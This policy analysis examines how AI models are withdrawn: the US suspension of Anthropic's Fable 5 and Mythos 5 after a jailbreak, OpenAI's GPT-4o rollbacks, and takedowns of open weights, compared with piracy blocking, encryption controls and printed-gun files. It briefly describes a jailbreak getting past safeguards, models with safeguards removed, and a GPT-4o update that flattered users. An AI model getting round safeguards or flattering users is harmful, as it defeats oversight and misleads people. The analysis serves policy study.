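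Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in June (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

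The return had conditions. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

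Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 took over those requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions.

The restrictions therefore eased from a full shutdown to access for approved users only, and then to limits on particular features. Starting with the mildest option would have spared most users, but the two sides disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. The ninety minutes available were enough to switch off a model, but probably not to train and test a new classifier. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers set triggers and prepare their responses in advance.

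Anthropic and the government also had no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first criterion if Anthropic's account of it is correct.

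### What the suspension achieved

The order quickly ended all public access to Fable 5. The public could not use the model for more than eighteen days, and nobody outside Anthropic could restart it. The order also gave the government leverage, because Anthropic made its commitments while its best products were offline.

The shutdown did much less to remove the ability that Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published evidence against it, and several of the models were publicly available for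 anyone to repeat the test.

The government's better argument concerned what a future jailbreak might release. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Later tests support the idea that there was a gap. In July, Kimi K3 failed at the most serious kind of attack on Chrome's software, while the best closed models often succeeded. Anyone who broke through all of Fable 5's safeguards would have gained capabilities they could not simply download. No tester had done this by June 12, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The eighteen-day suspension was therefore a precaution against such a jailbreak, and it is impossible to tell whether it prevented one.

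The shutdown also took Mythos away from defenders, who had been using it to find and patch flaws in their organisations' systems before attackers could exploit them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. The model's partial return on June 26 partly answered this objection, but it came two weeks later and left out many of the earlier users.

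### Z.ai's release the next day

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the suspension. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe this launch, along with new models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese company Sakana, as the market's response to the order, and write that "none of this was coincidence".

The best evidence for Graylin and Rosenwasser's reading of the Z.ai launch is the announcement by its founder, Tang Jie, which a commenter copied into aloknnikhil's forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*. Tang called the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" deeply regrettable and promised the launch for 5:21 that evening, "at this special moment". Lutnick's letter had reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the day before. The match could be an accident, since 521 is also Chinese internet slang for "I love you", but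 it looks deliberate because the announcement opens with the restriction. Graylin and Rosenwasser also quote Sakana's marketing, which is similarly direct in promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They offer little evidence for the Rio model beyond the date.

This is good evidence that Z.ai shaped its launch around the suspension, but not that the suspension led Z.ai to build the model. Training a model with over 700 billion parameters takes longer than a day, and Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. The suspension may have brought the launch date forward. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, notes that only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model on June 13, and that the weights followed on June 16. That gap could be a sign of a rushed launch, but companies often stagger their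 releases anyway.

GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute for Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,587 on a test of long office projects, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual formula for such ratings, GLM-5.2 would lose to Fable 5 in about 86% of direct comparisons and to Opus 4.8 in about 63%. Someone who wanted the best replacement for this kind of work, regardless of price, could have stayed with Anthropic and used Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was much cheaper than Fable 5, averaging $2.40 per task compared with $31.

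Investors expected Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to benefit. Its shares closed 32.8% higher on the Monday after the launch, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets*. But a strong new model would probably have raised the price even without the suspension.

### When people rely on a model

Withdrawing a model usually gets harder the longer people have used it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. They worried that developers would hesitate to withdraw a model that many products depended on, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, occurring within months.

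On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. The rollback was easy because few people had grown used to the update and everyone got back a model they already knew.

The next withdrawal went badly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI considered the new model better, but many users wanted the old one. Some had built their work around it, and others said losing it was like losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He also said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of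 technology.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then it had given its newer models a warmer tone and more ways to adjust their personality, and it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

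OpenAI had six months to win people over to a substitute because it was replacing an old product. A company that has to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons may have only hours, and it can't calm its users by bringing the model back. Users may also like the trait that makes the model harmful. OpenAI traced the flattery in the April update partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

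Businesses can struggle to identify where they depend on a model. After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for anything that might call either model. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. A company that moves to another model may also have to test the replacement and check it against promises to customers and rules on handling data.

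The replacement may also do the job less well. In *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a ServeTheHome writer described a software project that had progressed steadily with Fable 5 but stopped when the model was suspended, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and suspending a model that companies had used for a year would have disrupted far more work. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. They recommend that developers arrange fallback systems for critical customers in advance and include the right to restrict a model in their contracts.

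Foreign governments and companies also worry that Washington can cut off their access. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The quick reversal didn't necessarily reassure them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile.

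Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such customers will now look for alternatives, and that the most available are Chinese and open-weight. If so, each suspension of a hosted model would push some users towards models that nobody can suspend. They report that Chinese open-weight models reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. This evidence is suggestive at best, because much of that growth must have come before June 12 and they give no figures for customers who left Anthropic because of the suspension.

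## Withdrawing weights that have been published

A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch the model off. It can only stop offering the weights and try to get other people to stop too. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open-weight models, and GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software code.

A thorough takedown would have four steps. The developer deletes its own page for the model, the hosting site disables other users' copies, the developer sends legal notices to mirrors (sites or accounts that offer a copy), and companies that run the model for customers stop offering it. None of the takedowns below included all four steps.

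| Model | Came down | Time on offer | Who acted, and the stated reason | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | June 2022 | A few days | Hugging Face, because of the harm its output could do | Copies on the Internet Archive and file-sharing networks |
| LLaMA | March 2023 | Over two weeks after a leak | Meta, for copyright infringement | Copies on file-sharing networks |
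| WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | Hours | Microsoft, because the team had skipped a safety test | Re-uploads on Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | August 2024 | Nearly two years | Runway, as a "planned deprecation" | A copy on Hugging Face with millions of downloads |
| Gemma | October 2025 | Months | Google, "to prevent confusion", and only from one website | The weights, and access through Google's programming interface |
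| Lens | 2026 | Unknown | Microsoft, apparently without a public reason | Re-uploads on Hugging Face |
| Mage-Flow | About the end of July 2026 | About eight days | Microsoft, apparently without a public reason | Re-uploads and converted versions on Hugging Face |
| A GLM-5.3 derivative | October 2026 | Unknown | Hugging Face, without a public reason | Similar derivatives, including one from the same uploader |

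### Deleting the original page

A developer can delete its own download page in minutes, without anyone's permission. The old address then returns an error, which breaks any software that loads the model from there. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can upload them again.

Even a few hours online can be too long for a withdrawal to work. On April 15, 2024, Microsoft's WizardLM research team announced in *Introducing WizardLM-2* that it had published two language models and would publish a third within days. Microsoft took the two models down a few hours later. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that company policy requires an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) quotes the team's apology for having "accidentally missed" a test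 for toxic output.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Halting the release did keep the third model, with 70 billion parameters, out of circulation, because the team had not uploaded it yet.

Microsoft's image generator Mage-Flow was available for longer. Microsoft (2026) dates the release to July 22, and the company removed the model from Hugging Face about eight days later. A user, M-vdBerg, then posted an unmodified copy, *Mage-Flow*, with checksums (hashes that let people check that a file matches the original). To use the copy, a programmer only has to replace Microsoft's name with M-vdBerg's in one line of code.

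Some copies of published weights are made before anyone considers withdrawing them. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the weights in a format for ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, along with a compressed version. People routinely make such conversions for convenience, and they can later serve as backups. This happened with Lens, another image generator, which Microsoft had released with its code and weights, as The Decoder reported, and later removed. SceneWorks' *Lens (base)* is a version that developers rebuilt from Comfy-Org's conversion. Only one of its four parts was specific to Lens. Microsoft could not have withdrawn the other three, which were public files from OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs.

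Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. Pressure had been building since December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to sexual images of children in a database that developers had used to train image generators. Stanford called this version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still public, and that it came down days later. Runway said only that it was retiring research models that nobody had actively maintained. That may be true, but the timing suggests that outside pressure at least contributed.

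Runway's deletion did not affect other people's copies on Hugging Face or other sites. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had also been hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### What the host can do

A hosting site can restrict a model without the developer's consent, and it has milder options than deletion. In 2022, Hugging Face tried several of these on GPT-4chan within days. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, made the model by training an existing one on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan discussion board. Kilcher then let it post there more than 30,000 times.

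Hugging Face first disabled the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser, but left the weights available. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion that a user called KCramer started on the model's page, critics replied that the greater risk came from people who downloaded the weights and automated their posts. Users had already downloaded the weights over a thousand times. Hugging Face then rushed out a gate that required users to accept conditions before downloading the files.

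It eventually blocked the weights "indefinitely". Its staff explained in a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, that they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. They also told Kilcher not to link to copies elsewhere and to remove the checksums for them. But users had already put the weights on the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, and shared them as torrents. A torrent lets people download a file from each other's computers, so there is no central copy for a host to delete.

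The block also led at least one company, Cynthia Systems, to promise in the same discussion that it would back up models that others might consider inappropriate or controversial.

Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case in June 2022, although its terms of service allowed it to remove anything at its sole discretion. It has since written detailed rules. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host could judge: what the uploader intended, how people have actually misused the model, and what it could plausibly do. Intent is the easiest to judge because the uploader often states it in the model's name or description. Judging misuse requires monitoring the outside world, and judging potential requires expertise and testing.

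In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, apparently judging its intent from a name that included the words "for offensive cyber". But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another version without safeguards from the same uploader, under a plainer name. The site also still hosted other people's models that were openly advertised for use in cyberattacks, so Hugging Face was not consistently applying even a standard based on intent. It did not answer questions about why it had removed only one model. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

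Hosts may also wait for someone with a legal claim to complain formally. In an earlier dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, a Hugging Face employee wrote in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* that the site did not know what agreements Runway had with Stability AI, which had funded the model. Hugging Face marked the rights as disputed, asked both companies to comment publicly, and left the model up while it waited for a formal request.

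A host that has decided to ban a model can use hashes to find exact copies, such as M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow, but not modified ones. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper about models that produce sexual images without the subject's consent, describes weights as too large and unwieldy to analyse directly. Running a suspect model to test it isn't always acceptable, because it could create the images that the victim wants to prevent. The paper suggests that fingerprints, patterns that survive changes to a model, could help hosts recognise modified copies, but it treats this as an open problem.

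### Notices to mirrors

The developer can also try to get copies removed from sites it has no connection with. In the United States it usually does this through copyright law, which protects a site from liability for users' uploads if the site promptly removes material after a valid complaint. An uploader can contest the complaint but must give a name and address. The site can then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues.

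Meta tried to withdraw the weights of its language model LLaMA after they leaked. It had released the model in February 2023 only to researchers it approved individually. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that anyone could then easily get the model through several torrents. One person asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository (a project's collection of files) that helped people download Meta's LLaMA model. Meta said that most or all of the repository's forks, copies made by other GitHub users, also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

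A single notice therefore removed hundreds of repositories, the most that any one notice removed in these cases. It could reach that many because GitHub records which repositories are forks of which. A copy of the same files uploaded as a new project would not have been part of the fork network, and the notice had no effect on the torrents.

### Companies that run the model

Google's partial withdrawal of Gemma 3 affected only people who used the model on one of Google's own websites.

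In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Google responded that it had built the model for developers and researchers, not for consumers or factual questions (Fortune, 2025). On October 31 Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, according to VentureBeat, and could still download the weights.

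*Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, objected that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the hundreds of applications in which developers had already deployed the same weights. It also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, although a figure that large almost certainly counts downloads rather than people. The objection is correct about the applications, but the removal still addressed part of the problem, because AI Studio was probably the easiest place for a casual visitor to mistake Gemma for a source of facts.

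Losing commercial hosts matters more for models that need expensive hardware. Mage-Flow needs roughly 18 to 20 GB of memory, more than most laptops can provide, and none of Hugging Face's partner companies runs M-vdBerg's copy, according to the copy's page on the site. Someone without a suitable graphics card would have to rent one or find a compressed version. The companies may never have offered Mage-Flow during its eight days online, so the current lack of hosts does not prove that they dropped it.

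### What a licence lets the developer do

Microsoft released Mage-Flow and Lens under the MIT licence, which lets anyone with a copy of the software use, change and redistribute it. The two WizardLM-2 models came with the similar Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't use the word "irrevocable", but it also doesn't say how the owner could end that permission.

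A developer can stop offering a model under a permissive licence such as MIT, but people who already have a copy generally keep their permission and can pass the copy on. M-vdBerg relies on the MIT licence to redistribute Mage-Flow. M-vdBerg offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks, but this appears to be a courtesy rather than a legal duty. The copy's page also repeats Microsoft's statement that the model is for research only and says this restriction still applies. The MIT licence contains no such limit, so the statement is probably more advice than a legal condition.

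Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant the licence for WizardLM-2 if they needed the safety board's approval to publish. A court might have rejected this, since outsiders could reasonably assume that anyone using an official Microsoft account was acting for the company. None of the news coverage reports that Microsoft made this argument.

Restrictive licences give a developer more legal means to withdraw weights. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, forbids users to generate spam, impersonate people or post fake reviews. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains that any breach of the Llama 3 licence lets Meta terminate it, and that the user must then delete the weights and any derivatives. This deletion requirement is the closest that a standard licence comes to a recall.

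But Meta can use this clause only if a licensee breaches the licence. If Meta decided that Llama 3 was too dangerous, the clause would not let it demand copies back from a company that had followed the rules. A developer could write a licence that it may end at any time, for any reason, but businesses would then be reluctant to build on the model.

Meta also has to know who has the copy. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Heretic, a project that makes a tool for removing models' safeguards, removed its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice. An anonymous person running Llama at home would never receive such a notice. People who got LLaMA from the 2023 leak had no licence, so Meta had about as strong a claim against them as it could have had, but it could not easily identify them.

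It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights during training. A site may comply with a notice without settling this question, but an uploader who fought the notice in court might win.

### How much a takedown deters

Many people conclude from these cases that takedowns are futile. 404 Media wrote that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". US senators warned Meta in a letter that open-source models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors" (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

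Even if determined users can always find a copy, a takedown may deter casual ones, who might not look further once the original page is gone. How many it deters depends largely on how hard other copies are to find.

After most of these takedowns, finding another copy of the weights was very easy. A community account on Hugging Face had posted Stable Diffusion 1.5 under almost the same name by September 7, 2024, nine days after Runway deleted the original. The copy's listing later showed 2.36 million downloads. When a user called aki0327 asked on the site's forum why the original page returned an error, someone replied with the name of the copy, so the takedown would have delayed a casual user by a few minutes.

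But Runway and Microsoft deleted only their own pages, and Hugging Face left other people's copies up. GPT-4chan is a better test of what a host can achieve, because Hugging Face blocked the weights and prohibited links to them. People then had to look on another site and check that the file was genuine. Even so, users had posted links to Internet Archive copies in the discussions on the model's page before the prohibition, and anyone who read those discussions could still find them.

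When one site bans a model, users can move it to another. Users re-uploaded some 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

No published study appears to have measured downloads or re-uploads before and after a model's removal. The Stable Diffusion figure doesn't allow that comparison because it doesn't include how many downloads the original had been getting. Gorwa and Veale also found it unclear what Hugging Face's download figures count, since software may download the same model automatically many times.

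10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) comes closest to such a study. It counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and March 2026, about 2.4 copies for each original. 10a Labs concludes that removing the originals does not meaningfully reduce availability.

The count shows that many copies would survive such a removal, but not how many users would find them. The copies are also unevenly spread across models. One producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Some models probably had no copies, so deleting the original could have ended public access to them. Such a takedown would attract little attention, so the well-known cases probably make takedowns look less effective than they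 are. Still, none of the well-known takedowns removed a widely used model from circulation.

Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a host could remove far more copies by acting against these accounts than by pursuing the more than 1,000 people who made the originals. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist elsewhere, but did not measure whether fewer people downloaded them afterwards. Hugging Face could check this in its logs by comparing downloads of the removed models and their remaining copies with downloads of similar models that stayed up. Researchers have made similar comparisons for pirated music and films.

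## How well blocking worked against copied music, encryption and gun designs

Pirated films and music, encryption software and gun designs all circulated as files that anyone could copy for almost nothing and keep forever. Governments tried to restrict each of them after release, as they might with a model's weights. Studies of film piracy are the most useful, because researchers could measure what people did before and after the restrictions.

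### The Megaupload shutdown

Megaupload, once the thirteenth most visited site on the internet, let people store files and share links to them. Many of the files were pirated films. On January 19, 2012, the US Department of Justice shut the site down and seized its servers, which took the files on them offline.

Film sales vary with the seasons and new releases, so a rise after Megaupload's shutdown would prove little on its own. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, therefore compared 12 countries where the site had been popular to different degrees. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site, compared with under 2% in the United States. If the shutdown led pirates to use legal shops, sales should have risen most in countries like Spain.

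Weekly figures from three major film studios showed this pattern. Digital film sales rose by roughly a further 3% for each additional percentage point of internet users who had visited the two sites. Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. They found no such pattern when they repeated the comparison for the following winter, which had no shutdown.

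This was a valuable gain for the studios, but few of the people who had lost the sites started paying. The studios gained between 54,000 and 66,000 sales and rentals a week. The two sites had had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December, so this was about one extra sale or rental a week for every 400 former visitors. The true gain is higher, because the data leave out DVDs and other studios' films. The study also did not measure piracy, so it doesn't show how many of the others found another pirate site.

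### Blocking one site, then 19, then 53

Site blocking is weaker than a shutdown because the pirated files stay online and internet providers only stop connecting their customers to certain sites. In 2012, British courts ordered the country's six largest providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site. The courts added 19 sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

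These providers had 98% of the market, so there was no unaffected part of the country to use for comparison. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) instead compared people who had visited the blocked sites often with those who had visited rarely or never. A popular new series might change everyone's habits, but a block should mainly affect people who had used the blocked sites. The method assumes that the habits of heavy and light users would have changed in parallel without the block. In the months before the 2014 block, the two groups' use of legal streaming did change in parallel, but their visits to other pirate sites did not quite do so.

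| Block | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Fell by 80% to 95% | Rose at other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell by 80% to 90% | Fell at file-storage sites, but not at torrent sites | Rose by 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell by 88% | Fell, by an uncertain amount | Rose by 7% to 12% |

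Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better because it made pirated films harder to find. Someone who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find a new site, learn how to use it and risk downloading malicious software.

In 2013, visits fell only at file-storage sites. Some of the blocked sites listed links to films on those storage sites, so blocking them would have made these films in particular harder to find. The drop fits less well with the idea that the larger blocks frightened people by showing that the authorities were serious, because fear should have reduced piracy of every kind.

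Earlier research on single sites fits this explanation. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after internet providers there blocked The Pirate Bay. A German study found that new sites appeared when police closed Kino.to, a popular site that listed links.

### Why total piracy fell by only a fifth

Visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by almost 90%, but total piracy fell much less. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) estimated a drop of 22% among people who had used those sites and 16% among all the internet users in its data.

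The difference is mostly because the 53 blocked sites received only a quarter of their users' visits to pirate sites. In the three months before the blocks, these users made about 342,000 visits to pirate sites of all kinds, including about 87,000 to the 53 sites. Losing 88% of those 87,000 visits reduces the total by 22%.

This calculation assumes that the blocks caused the entire fall in visits to the blocked sites and that none of those visits moved to other pirate sites. The data give some support to the second assumption, since heavy users of the blocked sites did not increase their visits to other pirate sites more than light users did. Some heavy users turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around a block by routing the connection through another computer, but few people in the sample used them.

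Both British studies followed people for only three months after each block, so the effects may have faded later. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36%, but sales returned to their earlier level after six months, when enforcement became lax. The American film industry's trade association helps fund the research programme that produced the British and Megaupload studies, although it had no control over the results.

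### The part played by legal streaming

Blocking a pirate site is more likely to work if people have an easy legal way to watch the same films. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012 and cost less than £10 a month. By the time of the two larger blocks, many more people were using it and similar services.

This makes it harder to compare the three blocks. The 2012 block may have failed because it covered only one site, as Danaher and colleagues argue, but paid streaming was also still new at the time. A study would have to vary the number of blocked sites and the quality of the legal alternative separately to tell how much each mattered.

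Most of the lost visits to pirate sites did not become visits to legal ones. The 2016 paper estimates that the 53-site block prevented about 25,800 visits to pirate sites and led to about 2,300 extra visits to legal streaming sites, or 9 for every 100 prevented. This is a minimum for the shift to legal sources, because people could also have bought DVDs or rented films online. Visits to free sites with advertising rose by 10% and visits to subscription sites by 6%, though the 6% estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Price may therefore have mattered as well as convenience.

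### PGP and the export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later court case, he explained that he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. A bill before the US Senate had called for manufacturers to give the government a way to read encrypted messages.

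PGP soon spread around the world. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence, and the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. A reader abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into working software. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the book needed an export licence, but Zimmermann reported that it never got an answer. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts a similar case, in which the department had ruled that an engineer could freely export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The rule therefore made exporting the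 code less convenient but did not keep it inside the country.

The controls did slow the spread of encryption among ordinary users. An expert committee concluded in the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) that they had a "nontrivial impact" on its use worldwide. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose products with encryption built in. People who bought ordinary American software abroad got weak encryption or none. The committee cautioned that Americans did not use encryption much either, so lack of interest probably explained part of the low use abroad.

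The controls did much less to stop people who were determined to get encryption. A survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and the committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software. Major powers made their own encryption. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from targets of American intelligence, but many of these targets had more reason than most people to look for it.

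The policy also weakened security for ordinary users. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer. New America notes that many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so some American customers got the weak version too.

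The government relaxed the controls in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes looser rules for some commercial products in late 1996 and for medium-strength encryption in 1998. In January 2000 a new rule allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government users in all but a few countries. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, hoffmang9 recalls secretly preparing a copy of the PGP book for shipment abroad and writes, "Thus ended export controls on cryptography". Pressure from American software companies, which feared losing sales to foreign competitors, probably did more to end the controls than the book did, though the book showed how easily people could get around them.

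The controls may still have helped the intelligence agencies, which had aimed to delay strong encryption rather than prevent it. But a delay in ordinary use is weak evidence that the most important targets also started using it later.

### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make nearly all of its parts. According to the group, people downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take the files down while officials decided whether they fell under the export rules that had covered PGP. Wilson complied, but others had already posted copies on The Pirate Bay.

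The number of downloads is weak evidence of how many guns people made. Many downloaders were probably just curious, and making the pistol required a printer, time and some willingness to risk injury. No study appears to have measured how many people the order stopped from making one.

The lawsuits that followed were mostly about whether Defense Distributed could publish the files again. It sued the government in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the court allowed publication and the government eventually won, the files would still be online essentially forever, whereas if the court wrongly delayed publication, Defense Distributed could still publish later.

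In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked it. Lasnik rejected the argument that another posting would do no harm because copies were already online. He reasoned that a skilled user might find a file on an obscure site, but that posting it on a well-known public site would reach many more people. Wilson responded by selling the files directly to customers in the United States, which the court's order did not forbid.

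In 2020 the government tried to move most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, but Lasnik blocked that part of the change. The transfer took effect in 2021, after an appeals court lifted his order. The Commerce rules still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet.

Finding every copy of the Liberator files would now achieve little, because other designers have published more capable printed guns, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon released in 2020. The 2013 order covered particular files, and people no longer need those files to print a gun.

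### Casual and determined users

In all three cases, the restrictions had more effect on people who wanted something convenient than on people who wanted the forbidden thing itself. Casual users give up or accept a substitute when the easiest source is blocked, while determined users keep looking because no permitted product would do.

Danaher and colleagues estimate that after the 2014 blocks, total piracy fell by 28% among the heaviest users of the blocked sites but by only 8% among the lightest. The heaviest users had relied on those sites for more of their viewing, but that doesn't mean they were determined to pirate. They mostly wanted to watch films and television, which they could do legally. Someone who wants a model to help attack a hospital's computers has no legal service to switch to.

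A company might therefore see a large fall in downloads of a withdrawn model while serious misuse hardly changed. Suppose 100,000 people use the model, and 100 of them use it to cause serious harm. A takedown stops 80% of casual users but only 4% of determined ones. The result depends on how many of the 100 are determined:

| | Before | After, if all 100 are determined | After, if 50 are determined and 50 are casual |
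|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless users, all casual | 99,900 | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| People causing serious harm | 100 | 96 | 58 |
| Fall in total use | | 80% | 80% |
| Fall in serious misuse | | 4% | 42% |

Download counts would be almost the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to know who was misusing the model and why.

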